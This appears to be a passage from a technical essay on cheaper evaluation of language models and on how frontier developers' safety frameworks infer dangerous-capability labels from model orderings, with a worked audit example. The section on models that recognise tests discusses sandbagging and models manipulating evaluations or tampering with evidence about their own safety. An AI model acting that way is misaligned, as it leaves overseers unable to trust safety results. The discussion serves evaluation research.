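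Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used results from more than 3,000 models to fit the curves. They kept a tenth of the models for testing and converted each estimated ability back into a percentage score. These are the mean errors on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Adaptive questions | Error (points) | Error with 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
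| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

With a looser stopping rule, 30 to 32 questions gave almost the same errors. Li and colleagues report that their method needs up to 90% fewer questions than the whole benchmark. It needs between about a third and two thirds fewer than random selection does to reach similar accuracy.

Their method remained fairly accurate on newer models. On ARC, a set of science questions, they fitted the curves to models released before May 2024 and tested them on 322 later ones. The error rose from 3.2 points to 4.4. This loss of accuracy was far smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues found, perhaps because many of the later models were no stronger than the earlier ones.

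In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Zheng, Jiang and colleagues gave 38 models an unpublished medical exam. The curves for its 2,815 questions came from the answers of more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. The adaptive test needed 37 questions on average and cut the average time per model from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full exam.

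Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise result. In simulations with the same questions, the adaptive test took 58 questions to reach a standard error of 0.316, about a third fewer than the 89 that random selection took. The strongest models needed the longest tests. OpenAI's o1 answered 73 questions because few in the bank were hard enough for it, while some middling models answered 23.

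Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full exam. This is hard to believe. On the full exam, 12 pairs of neighbours in the ranking differ by 0.01 or less, while the adaptive test has a standard error of about 0.3. Each of those pairs should come out in the wrong order almost half the time, so the adaptive test should reproduce the whole ranking in fewer than one trial in a thousand.

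An evaluator who only wants a ranking can stop earlier on models that are far apart. The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) tests several models at once and stops when every pair of neighbours in the ranking is clearly separated or the budget runs out. While a pair is still uncertain, the method gives the next question to the model whose answer will reduce the uncertainty most per dollar. As in the theory of adaptive ranking, the closest neighbours take up most of the budget.

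In trials with four models at a time, the method used 2% of the questions and produced an average Kendall's tau of 0.75, so about one pair in eight was in the wrong order. Choosing the same number of questions at random gave a tau of 0.62. Of the pairs the method ranked with confidence, 99% were in the right order. But the curves must be fitted first, which is expensive, and Balkır and colleagues estimate that the method saves money only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset.

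Stopping a test when the results look clear enough can also distort them. A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the evaluator calculates it once. If the evaluator recalculates it at ten evenly spaced points during the test, the chance that at least one interval misses rises to about 19%. *CELEUS* points out that many efficient evaluation methods have this flaw and proposes intervals that stay valid however often the evaluator checks them.

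Adaptive tests of this kind also assume row order, because all their fitted curves rise with ability. Before testing, Li and colleagues removed questions on which results were only weakly related to models' total scores, and Balkır and colleagues removed those on which weaker models tended to do better. The remaining questions fit the assumption better than the original benchmark. The tests also give easier questions to a model that fails medium-difficulty ones, so they are unlikely to reveal an unexpected success on a hard question.

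### Correcting predictions with a random sample

The method that still worked for stronger models starts from a model's real results on a random sample of questions and uses predictions only to adjust for how hard that sample happened to be. *CollabEval*, developed at Google (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), is based on the same idea.

Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the evaluator runs 100 of them at random. The model gets 60% right. Earlier models' results lead to a prediction of 68% for these 100 questions and 70% for the whole benchmark. The sample was thus slightly harder than average, and the corrected estimate is

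60 + (70 − 68) = 62%.

The predictions were about eight points too high, but this error appears in both 70 and 68, so it cancels out. The correction averages zero over random samples, so it does not introduce bias however poor the predictions are. An evaluator who simply filled in the 900 missing results with predictions would have got about 69%.

The correction reduces variance if the predictions identify which questions the model finds hard. With a small sample from a large benchmark and the best weighting of the predictions, the variance falls by a factor of

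1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real results on individual questions. For a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls by 36% and the confidence interval becomes 20% narrower. The evaluator would otherwise need about 56% more questions for the same precision. If the correlation is zero, the predictions get no weight and the estimate is the ordinary average.

CollabEval predicts the missing results by matrix completion on a table of models and individual questions. To avoid biasing the correction, it splits the questions that the new models have answered into groups, hides the results for one group at a time, and predicts them from the rest.

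Fisch and colleagues tested CollabEval on five benchmarks, including translation, question answering and software repair. When the new model had answered only a small share of the questions, CollabEval's intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than those from the ordinary average. They contained the true score about 90% of the time, as intended. CollabEval needed about 45% of the questions to match the precision that the ordinary average reached with 60%. The gains were smallest when all the earlier models were weak, but even then CollabEval did no worse than the ordinary average.

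The guarantee requires questions chosen at random. If an adaptive test chose them, the model's average on those questions would no longer be a fair estimate of its overall score, and this formula would not correct the error. The guarantee also covers only averages. If the evaluator wants a label for one model on a task it has not attempted, there is no real result to correct the prediction with.

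Individual results are also harder to predict than averages. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variance in the complete parts of the benchmark table, but in the tables of individual questions that Fisch and colleagues used, it took up to 16 factors to explain half. Some of that variance comes from chance in single attempts, which no method can predict.

### How many tasks a guarantee requires

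In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues assume that the table of scores has rank r, apart from noise, and treat its r factors as hidden capabilities. They prove that with fewer than r tested tasks, no method can give a useful guarantee about the score on an untested task.

For example, if there are two capabilities and the only tested task depends on just the first, the result gives no information about the second, so a new task that depends on the second could have any score. In general, with r capabilities, fewer than r results leave at least one combination of capabilities unknown.

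Testing r tasks may not be enough either. The width of the guaranteed interval grows as

σ × √k / σ_min,

where σ is the noise, k is the size of the test, and σ_min, the smallest singular value of the tested tasks' weights, measures how well those tasks distinguish the capabilities. If two tested tasks have almost the same weights, σ_min is close to zero and the interval becomes very wide. Karuturi and colleagues therefore choose tasks that differ in what they measure, which halved the width compared with random tasks. Intervals meant to be right 95% of the time were within 0.8 percentage points of that target.

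Their table of 157 models and 86 tasks had an effective rank of 8, so a guarantee would need at least eight tasks. BenchPress used two factors and often predicted well from five benchmarks. These results are compatible because a median error describes typical benchmarks, while a guarantee has to cover every possible new task, including one that depends on a capability the tests missed. An evaluator looking for a rare dangerous capability needs the guarantee more than a low median error.

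This minimum does not apply if the evaluator knows an order. The staircase of 100 models and 99 tasks described earlier has rank 99, but with known orders and exact results, a binary search finds all of a model's labels in seven tests.

### From score errors to labels

An evaluator who uses BenchPress to label models has to know how often a prediction falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The median error of 4.6 points means that half of the predictions miss by more than that. If the errors followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would be 4.6 / 0.674, or about 6.8 points. The chance of a wrong label would then depend on how far the predicted score is from the threshold:

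| Distance from the threshold | All predictions | Most trusted fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 points | 38% | 23% |
| 5 points | 23% | 3% |
| 10 points | 7% | 0.01% |
| 15 points | 1.4% | below 0.01% |

To keep the risk below 5%, the evaluator would have to leave undecided every model whose predicted score is within about 11 points of the threshold. If predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, that would be 22% of the models. For the most trusted fifth of predictions, the distance falls to about 4.5 points. Far from the threshold, the real risk is higher than in the table, because very large errors are more common with BenchPress than under a normal distribution.

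A tolerance band makes some of these mistakes harmless. With a tolerance of 10 points, a prediction causes an error only if it misses by at least 10 points in the wrong direction. Under the same assumption, this happens for at most 7% of pairs. With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 23%.

Near the threshold, the evaluator has to run the benchmark itself. Zhang and colleagues report a mean error of 4.6 to 4.8 points with 50 random questions and about 2 points with 200, so running more of the benchmark's questions can eventually settle a close case. Running more questions from other benchmarks would not settle it if the model is unusually strong or weak on this one.

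All of these labels are for average scores on whole benchmarks, so they do not give the evaluator labels for individual tasks.

The main results of these trials do not include the share of model-task pairs that a method puts on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. Ranking results cannot replace this measure. A method that predicted every score exactly five points too low would rank all the models perfectly, but it would wrongly put below the threshold every model that exceeds it by less than five points. The share would be easy to measure, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos have published their table and code. One could hide half of the scores, predict them, and count the errors at several thresholds.

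## Evidence from dangerous-capability testing in practice

Developers make threshold decisions whenever they prepare a powerful model for release. Their safety frameworks list capabilities that could lead to severe harm and the safeguards each one requires. Developers rarely make these decisions just by comparing one success rate with a cutoff. But the frameworks contain rules that let one model's assessment cover another model, and those rules rely on an ordering of the models.

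### Thresholds written in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, describes its thresholds in words. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one applies to models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Two more concern the automation of research and sabotage by models with access to sensitive systems.

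OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

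Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) first identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each critical capability level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code leaves developers to define and justify their own risk tiers.

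OpenAI's "indicative threshold", a score on an automated test that it sets in advance, is the closest thing in these documents to the threshold p. Reaching this score shows only that the model may have the capability. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. The group considers all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests are, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

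Some thresholds are not about a model's own success rate at all. OpenAI's High threshold for biology asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. The relevant quantity is a difference between two groups of people:

U = P(a novice succeeds with the model) − P(a novice succeeds without it).

Measuring U is much harder than measuring an entry of the success matrix. Suppose 30 novices work with the model and 30 without it, and 30% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is 10, so even an effect this large is barely distinguishable from chance. An order in M also does not guarantee the same order in U, because a model that is better at doing a task alone may be worse at explaining it to a beginner.

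Other thresholds cover many tasks at once. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In a success matrix, this is a condition on a whole row. Even with a table of correct labels, the evaluator would still have to decide how many tasks count as "many".

### A threshold met before any model had reached it

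Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is even less like a success probability. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

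Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which multiplies "effective" computing by 9. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year. The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

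On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a financial filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card describing the tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

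This decision depends on how fast the rows improve between generations, on why they improve, and on a forecast for models that do not exist yet, so no method for filling in a success matrix could have produced it.

### When one model's assessment covers another

A full assessment takes experts, time and computing power, so none of the frameworks requires a new one for every change to a model. Their rules for skipping it amount to ordering assumptions:

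| Framework | What triggers a full assessment or new analysis | When an earlier assessment can cover another model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of a model significantly more capable than all those already analysed, besides regular reports every three to six months | The new model is not significantly more capable, or is similar enough to analyse together with others |
| OpenAI | A release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | The new model is a distilled, fine-tuned or compressed version of one below the High level |
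| Google DeepMind | First outside release of a new frontier model | A later version has no material increase in capability that could undermine the earlier conclusion |
| EU code | Before the model enters the market, and again after certain changes | The earlier assessment is still appropriate |

Anthropic's rule compares models by capability but does not specify the tasks. If a new model is not significantly more capable than one whose risks Anthropic has already analysed, the existing analysis stands until the next regular report. This is reasonable if dangerous capabilities rise and fall with general ability. The current trigger is a matter of judgement, whereas an earlier version of the policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the main training.

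Under OpenAI's rule, a model derived from one below the High level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. The rule covers models that OpenAI derives by distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs), quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory), or fine-tuning (training a model further).

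This assumption is strongest for quantization, because storing the same numbers less precisely is unlikely to add a skill. It is much weaker for fine-tuning, which is often meant to make a model better at something. A developer who fine-tunes a model on security work may create an exception like model D in the first example. The rule allows for this, but someone must have a reason to suspect the increase, and the most direct way to find one is to test for it.

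Google DeepMind screens later versions using their origin, size, and results on general benchmarks, and may also run shortened versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It can screen non-frontier models the same way. The general benchmarks support a conclusion about dangerous tasks only if models rank in the same order on both kinds of test. The shortened tests are more direct evidence because they measure the dangerous capabilities themselves.

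Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of five updates raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by 4 points, taking it from 5% to 25%. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, no single update looks important. Google DeepMind avoids this by comparing each new version with the last one that received a full assessment. OpenAI's rule does not specify whether a model that inherited its status can pass it on to the next one.

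Under a related exemption in the EU code, developers can skip the normally required testing by outside evaluators if a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison depends on benchmark results and on characteristics such as the models' architecture. Developers usually have this information only about their own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the exemption also removes a duty to publish certain summaries.

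A talk published as *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe, and it protects the others in a similar way, it may not have to repeat the whole argument for them. The similar protection matters because the largest model may be capable of dangerous tasks but safe because of its safeguards, and a weaker model without them could be more dangerous in practice.

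OpenAI also uses an ordering of its models to extend precautions to stronger ones. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools that involve "models of Sol capability or higher", Sol being an OpenAI model. The company's strictest security measures apply to Astra, a stronger model, and also to specialised cyber models and all other cyber-related work, so a model trained for hacking gets strict security even if its general ability is modest.

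All these rules are narrower than row order across a whole table, because they mostly compare a developer's own models. Such models often share data and methods, which makes an order more plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ordinary benchmarks, the Qwen models as released were hardly more consistent than the whole group.

### When a failed test does not show inability

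A success matrix for dangerous capabilities should record what a determined user could get a model to do. Tests usually underestimate this, by amounts that vary between models. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability.

Refusals are the simplest cause of low scores. Suppose a strong model succeeds at a dangerous task 60% of the time when it attempts it, but refuses three times out of four. Its measured success rate is 15%, so a weaker model that never refuses and succeeds 30% of the time appears better. At a threshold of 20%, the evaluator would label the weaker model capable and the stronger one incapable. Repeating the test 103 times, the number given by the earlier formula, would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong value.

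OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best supporting software available. If it plans to release the weights, the tests should also allow for fine-tuning by others. These choices determine which matrix is measured. The version that users can access and the version with its refusals removed belong in separate rows, and the second matters more if attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards.

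Poor technique can hide a capability as well. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic methods, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a user who can recognise a good result can pick out the success. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these gaps had made it seriously underestimate its models, and began to track the gaps.

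What a model can do also depends on its tools. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026, its *Path to Astra* described what the model could do "with the right tools and access". The same model without those tools would be a different row in the table. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant new feature can therefore trigger a new assessment even if the model has not changed. The European Commission's chapter lets developers schedule lighter tests according to how much computing a model can use while it works, or what it has access to.

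Google DeepMind notes that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than its own testers do, so low scores should be interpreted cautiously. It does not expect this for machine learning research, so there it can also use its own rate of progress as evidence. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, only seven of twelve company policies cover elicitation, while nine specify how often to run evaluations.

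Because better methods may always appear, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If models are ordered by capability and one passes a dangerous task, every stronger model passes it too, however poor the elicitation was. But a model that fails may have needed a better prompt or more tools, and weaker models may fail for the same reason, so the evaluator can't conclude that any of them lacks the capability. Rules that clear one model because a similar or stronger one did badly depend on inferring a lack of capability from failure.

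### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators can correct poor elicitation with more effort. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct because the model behaves differently in the test than in real use. OpenAI classes sandbagging as a research problem, not yet as a risk with its own threshold. It plans to respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance, or else by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model would have scored.

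Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It wants outside reviewers of its risk reports to understand how evaluations can mislead. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends asking whether they might have tampered with the evidence about their own safety, since AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis.

The evaluator then has two success matrices, one for behaviour during tests and one for behaviour in use. All the theorems and trials described so far concern the first. The test results could form a perfect staircase and still give the wrong labels for real use. If only some models recognise the tests, the two matrices may even rank the models differently, and checking the test results for crossing pairs would not reveal this.

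The problem may also make the strongest model a less reliable reference point. Under row order, its failure is the most informative result because it clears every weaker model. But a model with more general ability may also be better at telling a test from real use, so evaluators may have the least reason to trust that failure.

### Whether biology, cyber and research skills share an order

A crossing pair between a biology task and a cybersecurity task would refute row order for dangerous capabilities. Developers' threshold decisions are a poor place to look for such a pair, partly because the companies' categories differ. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cybersecurity, but the table of thresholds in Anthropic's current policy doesn't include one. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. Even where the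 categories match, each company defines its own thresholds and chooses its own tests.

The levels are also coarse. Two models could both be at the High level in biology and in cybersecurity even if one is much better at biology and the other much better at cybersecurity. That difference would matter to an evaluator who uses one model's results to predict the other's on a particular task, though not for safeguards that depend only on the level.

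OpenAI's models reached its thresholds in different fields at different times. In its discussion of Astra, OpenAI recalled that it had strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology. It announced its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity more than a year later. This is consistent with an order among the models, because even if each new model were better at everything than the last, the models would cross an easier threshold before a harder one.

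To settle the question, an evaluator would have to run the same biology, cybersecurity and research tests on models from several developers, with equally good elicitation for each. The sample should include specialised models, since these are the most likely exceptions. In Epoch AI's scores, Claude models did better than expected on computer use and worse on the hardest mathematics, which gives some reason to expect that models from different developers will change order from one test to another. OpenAI protects cyber models separately, which also suggests that it does not assume a single order.

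### The newest model

The newest model is often the strongest. When it is, ordering the models by strength helps least with the most important question, which is whether the newest model has new dangerous capabilities. If an older model passes a task, the evaluator can infer that the newest one passes it too. But if every older model fails, the newest may pass or fail, and there is no stronger model whose failure would show that the newest fails too. New dangerous capabilities are by definition tasks that all earlier models fail, so the evaluator has to test the newest model on each of them. Predictions from earlier models' scores are also least reliable for models stronger than any in the data.

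In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so Anthropic in effect met part of that requirement without waiting for a firm answer on whether the model had crossed it.

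OpenAI also acted before it was sure. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity and immediately extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Further evaluations led it to confirm the designation on 1 September. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. If the alarm had been false, the extra computing and delays would have been unnecessary, but OpenAI preferred that risk to leaving a dangerous model unmonitored for more than three weeks.

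Another response is to leave a safety margin. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that should give a warning if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. It can lower them or test more often if progress speeds up. Anthropic once aimed for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 it admitted that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. A margin replaces the missing upper bound with a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow. If new models improve twice as fast as forecast, a margin meant to last six months will last only three.

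If the newest model fails a dangerous task after thorough testing, that result is also informative about the other models. Suppose that a developer has 12 models and tests the strongest on 10 dangerous tasks. If it fails them all, row order implies that the other 11 fail them too, so 10 sets of tests clear all 120 model-task pairs. Starting with the weakest model would be far less efficient, because the other 11 could still pass the tasks it fails. The EU talk's example of a large, a medium and a small model uses the same logic. But a wrong result for the strongest model can produce up to 12 wrong labels per task, so it makes sense to use most of the saved effort to test that model more thoroughly.

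### The case for cheap screening

The objections so far compare inference from an order with a full assessment, but for many models the realistic alternative is no dangerous-capability testing at all. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. In their introduction to the European Commission's text, they warn that hundreds of models may exceed the AI Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They want the Commission to limit the rules to the most advanced models. If it did, many of the others would have no outside check unless someone tested them cheaply.

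OpenAI makes a similar argument about its own releases. Because it can now improve and release models more often, it relies on automated tests it can run every time, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still work. The EU chapter also allows lighter tests throughout a model's life, and their results can lead to a fuller assessment. Both systems use lighter tests to decide where to run more intensive ones.

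An assumed order used in this way can be wrong without making matters worse. Suppose an evaluator has enough money to test ten models fully and uses cheap results to choose which of a hundred others should get a brief test. If the order is wrong, some of the brief tests will go to the wrong models, but without the screen none of the hundred would have had one. A few random tests of models predicted to be harmless would also give the evaluator a chance of finding a model with one unexpected strength.

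The danger is that developers will treat a low screening result as a reason not to test further. OpenAI's framework permits this when a model stays below every indicative threshold in the company's own automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group may then conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. That decision at least rests on direct tests of the model in the relevant field. An inference from general benchmarks or from a sibling model would be a much weaker reason to stop testing, especially if the model is new, specialised or poorly elicited. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's rules for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. If developers published which models they tested and which they cleared by inference, outsiders could choose some of the cleared models and test them directly.

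## A screening plan worked through with numbers

This example is invented. An evaluator has 12 models and 20 tasks and wants a label for each of the 240 pairs. The threshold is 0.5, the tolerance is 0.15, and the evaluator accepts a 1% chance of error on each tested pair. By Hoeffding's inequality, 103 attempts per pair are enough, so testing every pair takes 24,720 attempts.

The models are numbered 1 to 12 from strongest to weakest, and the tasks 1 to 20 from easiest to hardest. Models 1 to 12 pass the easiest 14, 12, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 tasks, respectively.

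### What known orders save

An evaluator who knows both orders can trace the staircase boundary between passes and fails in at most 12 + 20 − 1 = 31 tests. This example takes all 31, with 12 passes and 19 fails. Those tests take 3,193 attempts, and testing everything would take 7.7 times as many. The evaluator infers the other 209 labels (70 passes and 139 fails).

A separate binary search for each model takes at most 5 tests, so the 12 models need at most 60 pairs and 6,180 attempts in total. This is nearly twice as many as the walk, but it may finish sooner because the 12 searches can run in parallel, in five rounds. The walk needs 31 rounds because each test depends on the one before. Ling and colleagues count this waiting time as a drawback of adaptive testing. They add that models take different tests, which makes their results harder to compare and reproduce.

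If a thirteenth model arrives later, a binary search labels it with at most 5 tests, or 515 attempts instead of 2,060.

The 1% limit applies to each test, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the walk could be as high as 31%. The real chance is smaller because Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the chance of a mistake on each test. A model that succeeds 35% of the time, the highest rate that still counts as a fail, passes a test of 103 attempts only about 0.1% of the time, so the chance of a mistake in the walk is at most about 3%. The worst single mistake would be a false pass on the first test, of model 1 on task 20, which would mislabel six pairs.

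### Three exceptions

Now suppose three models each have one unexpected strength. Model 5 succeeds 80% of the time on task 13, model 9 on task 19, and model 12 on task 17. The evaluator has inferred a fail for all three pairs.

The walk never tests these pairs, so the exceptions would not change its results, however many attempts the evaluator made at each test.

An exception can cause more errors if a search tests it. Suppose that model 12 could also do task 11, where its binary search starts. The search would move to harder tasks, record fails on tasks 16, 14 and 12, and label tasks 1 to 11 as passes. Nine of those labels, for tasks 2 to 10, would be wrong.

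### Adding a random audit

The evaluator can look for exceptions by testing a random sample of the inferred pairs. Election officials face the same problem when they recount the paper ballots from some precincts to check the electronic totals. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, work out how many precincts officials need to recount.

If the evaluator audits 60 of the 209 inferred pairs, 149 remain unchecked. The chance that all three exceptions are among those 149 is

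(149 × 148 × 147) / (209 × 208 × 207) = 0.36.

The audit therefore finds at least one exception 64% of the time. It adds 6,180 attempts, for a total of 9,373, so the saving falls from 7.7-fold to 2.6-fold. Other audit sizes give:

| Inferred pairs audited | Chance of finding at least one of the three | Total attempts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3,193 | 7.7-fold |
| 30 | 37% | 6,283 | 3.9-fold |
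| 60 | 64% | 9,373 | 2.6-fold |
| 132 | 95% | 16,789 | 1.5-fold |
| 209 | 100% | 24,720 | none |

The 132 comes from a formula that Aslam and colleagues recommend for use with a pocket calculator. To find at least one of b exceptions among N pairs with probability c, the evaluator audits

(N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b))

pairs, rounded up. If there were only one exception, this would require auditing 199 of the 209 pairs, which would leave almost no saving.

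An audit that finds one exception has probably missed others. An audit of 60 pairs finds 0.86 exceptions on average, out of three, and finds all three only 2% of the time. An evaluator who finds one should therefore test more of the inferred pairs. But the result may also be a testing error, since a 1% error rate produces an average of 0.6 false exceptions in 60 tests. Repeating the test on the suspicious pair takes another 103 attempts and nearly rules out an error.

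These calculations assume that a test always detects an exception when the audit reaches one. A 1% error rate would lower the 64% figure by less than a percentage point. If poor elicitation made the test miss half of the exceptions the audit reached, the figure would fall to 37%.

### When the audit finds nothing

The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate for an audit that finds no exceptions. If 60 random tests find none, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the exception rate is below 3/60, or 5%.

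The exact calculation accounts for the fact that the audit covers a large share of the inferred pairs. An audit of 60 pairs would miss every exception 4.4% of the time if the 209 inferred pairs contained nine, and 6.3% of the time if they contained eight. A clean audit therefore rules out nine or more exceptions at 95% confidence, but not eight, which would be 3.8% of the inferred pairs. All eight would be among the 149 unchecked pairs, making up 5.4% of them.

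*Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory guidance on searching buildings for contamination, uses the same calculation and requires a random choice of what to test. If the evaluator picks the 60 pairs for convenience, or the developer picks them, a clean result does not support the 5% limit. Evaluators can still check pairs that look suspicious, such as a cyber model on cyber tasks, but they should add these to the random sample rather than count them as part of it.

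### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far, both kinds of error have counted equally. Now suppose that passing a task means a model has a dangerous capability, and that missing one is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

Let q be the probability that a particular pair is dangerous, and let a false alarm cost 1. Clearing the pair without a test costs 50q on average, and flagging it costs 1 − q. Flagging is cheaper when

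50q > 1 − q, or q > 1/51.

The evaluator should therefore flag any pair that isn't worth testing and has more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If both errors were equally bad, the cutoff would be 50%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general rule and points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

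Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If safeguards cost 1 whether or not the model is dangerous, a correct flag costs 1 too, and the cutoff becomes 1/50. The difference is small here but would matter if safeguards cost nearly as much as a miss.

People may find such a low cutoff hard to accept. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the equivalent decision in medicine of when to treat a patient who may have tuberculosis. The cutoff calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment is about 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. Evaluators should therefore agree on the costs and calculate the cutoff before they see any results.

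The cost ratio also changes which pairs to audit. An exception among the 139 inferred fails is a miss and costs 50, while one among the 70 inferred passes is a false alarm and costs 1. If exceptions are equally likely in both groups, the inferred fails account for 99% of the expected cost. A random audit of all 209 pairs would use about 20 of its 60 tests on inferred passes. If the evaluator uses all 60 on inferred fails, the chance of finding at least one of the three exceptions rises from 64% to 82%.

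### Whether to test the remaining pairs

After auditing 60 inferred fails, the evaluator has to decide what to do with the other 79. This requires an estimate of q, not just an upper limit. If every exception rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next pair is an exception is

(exceptions found + 1) / (pairs audited + 2).

This is 1/62, or 1.6%, after a clean audit, which is just below the cutoff of 1/51, or about 2.0%. One exception raises it to 2/62, or 3.2%, which is above the cutoff. If no more tests were possible, that exception would change the decision from clearing all of the remaining pairs to flagging them.

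Testing is usually better than either. De Rooij and colleagues give formulas for the range of probabilities in which a test is worth doing, and note that the range narrows if the test itself is costly. For a test that is wrong 1% of the time in each direction, the range is:

| Cost of one test (false alarm = 1) | Clear without testing below | Flag without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 66% |
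| 0.1 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 33% |
| 0.96 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

At a cost above 0.96, testing is never worthwhile, and the evaluator simply flags every pair above 1/51.

For q = 1/62, a test is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.79 times as much as a false alarm. At two dollars per attempt, 103 attempts cost $206, so the evaluator should test the remaining inferred fails if a false alarm costs more than about $260. A needless expert study would cost far more than that, so the evaluator should test all 139 inferred fails even after a clean audit. Together with the walk, this comes to 170 pairs and 17,510 attempts. Testing everything would take only 1.4 times as many attempts.

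### When the evaluator doesn't know the models' order

The walk requires the order of both the models and the tasks, but a binary search for each model requires only the order of the tasks. An evaluator who doesn't know which models are stronger can therefore label the whole table with 6,180 attempts. The searches also rank the models by showing how many tasks each one passes.

If the evaluator knows only the models' order, a binary search for each task takes at most 4 tests, so the full screening requires testing at most 80 model-task pairs, with 8,240 attempts in total.

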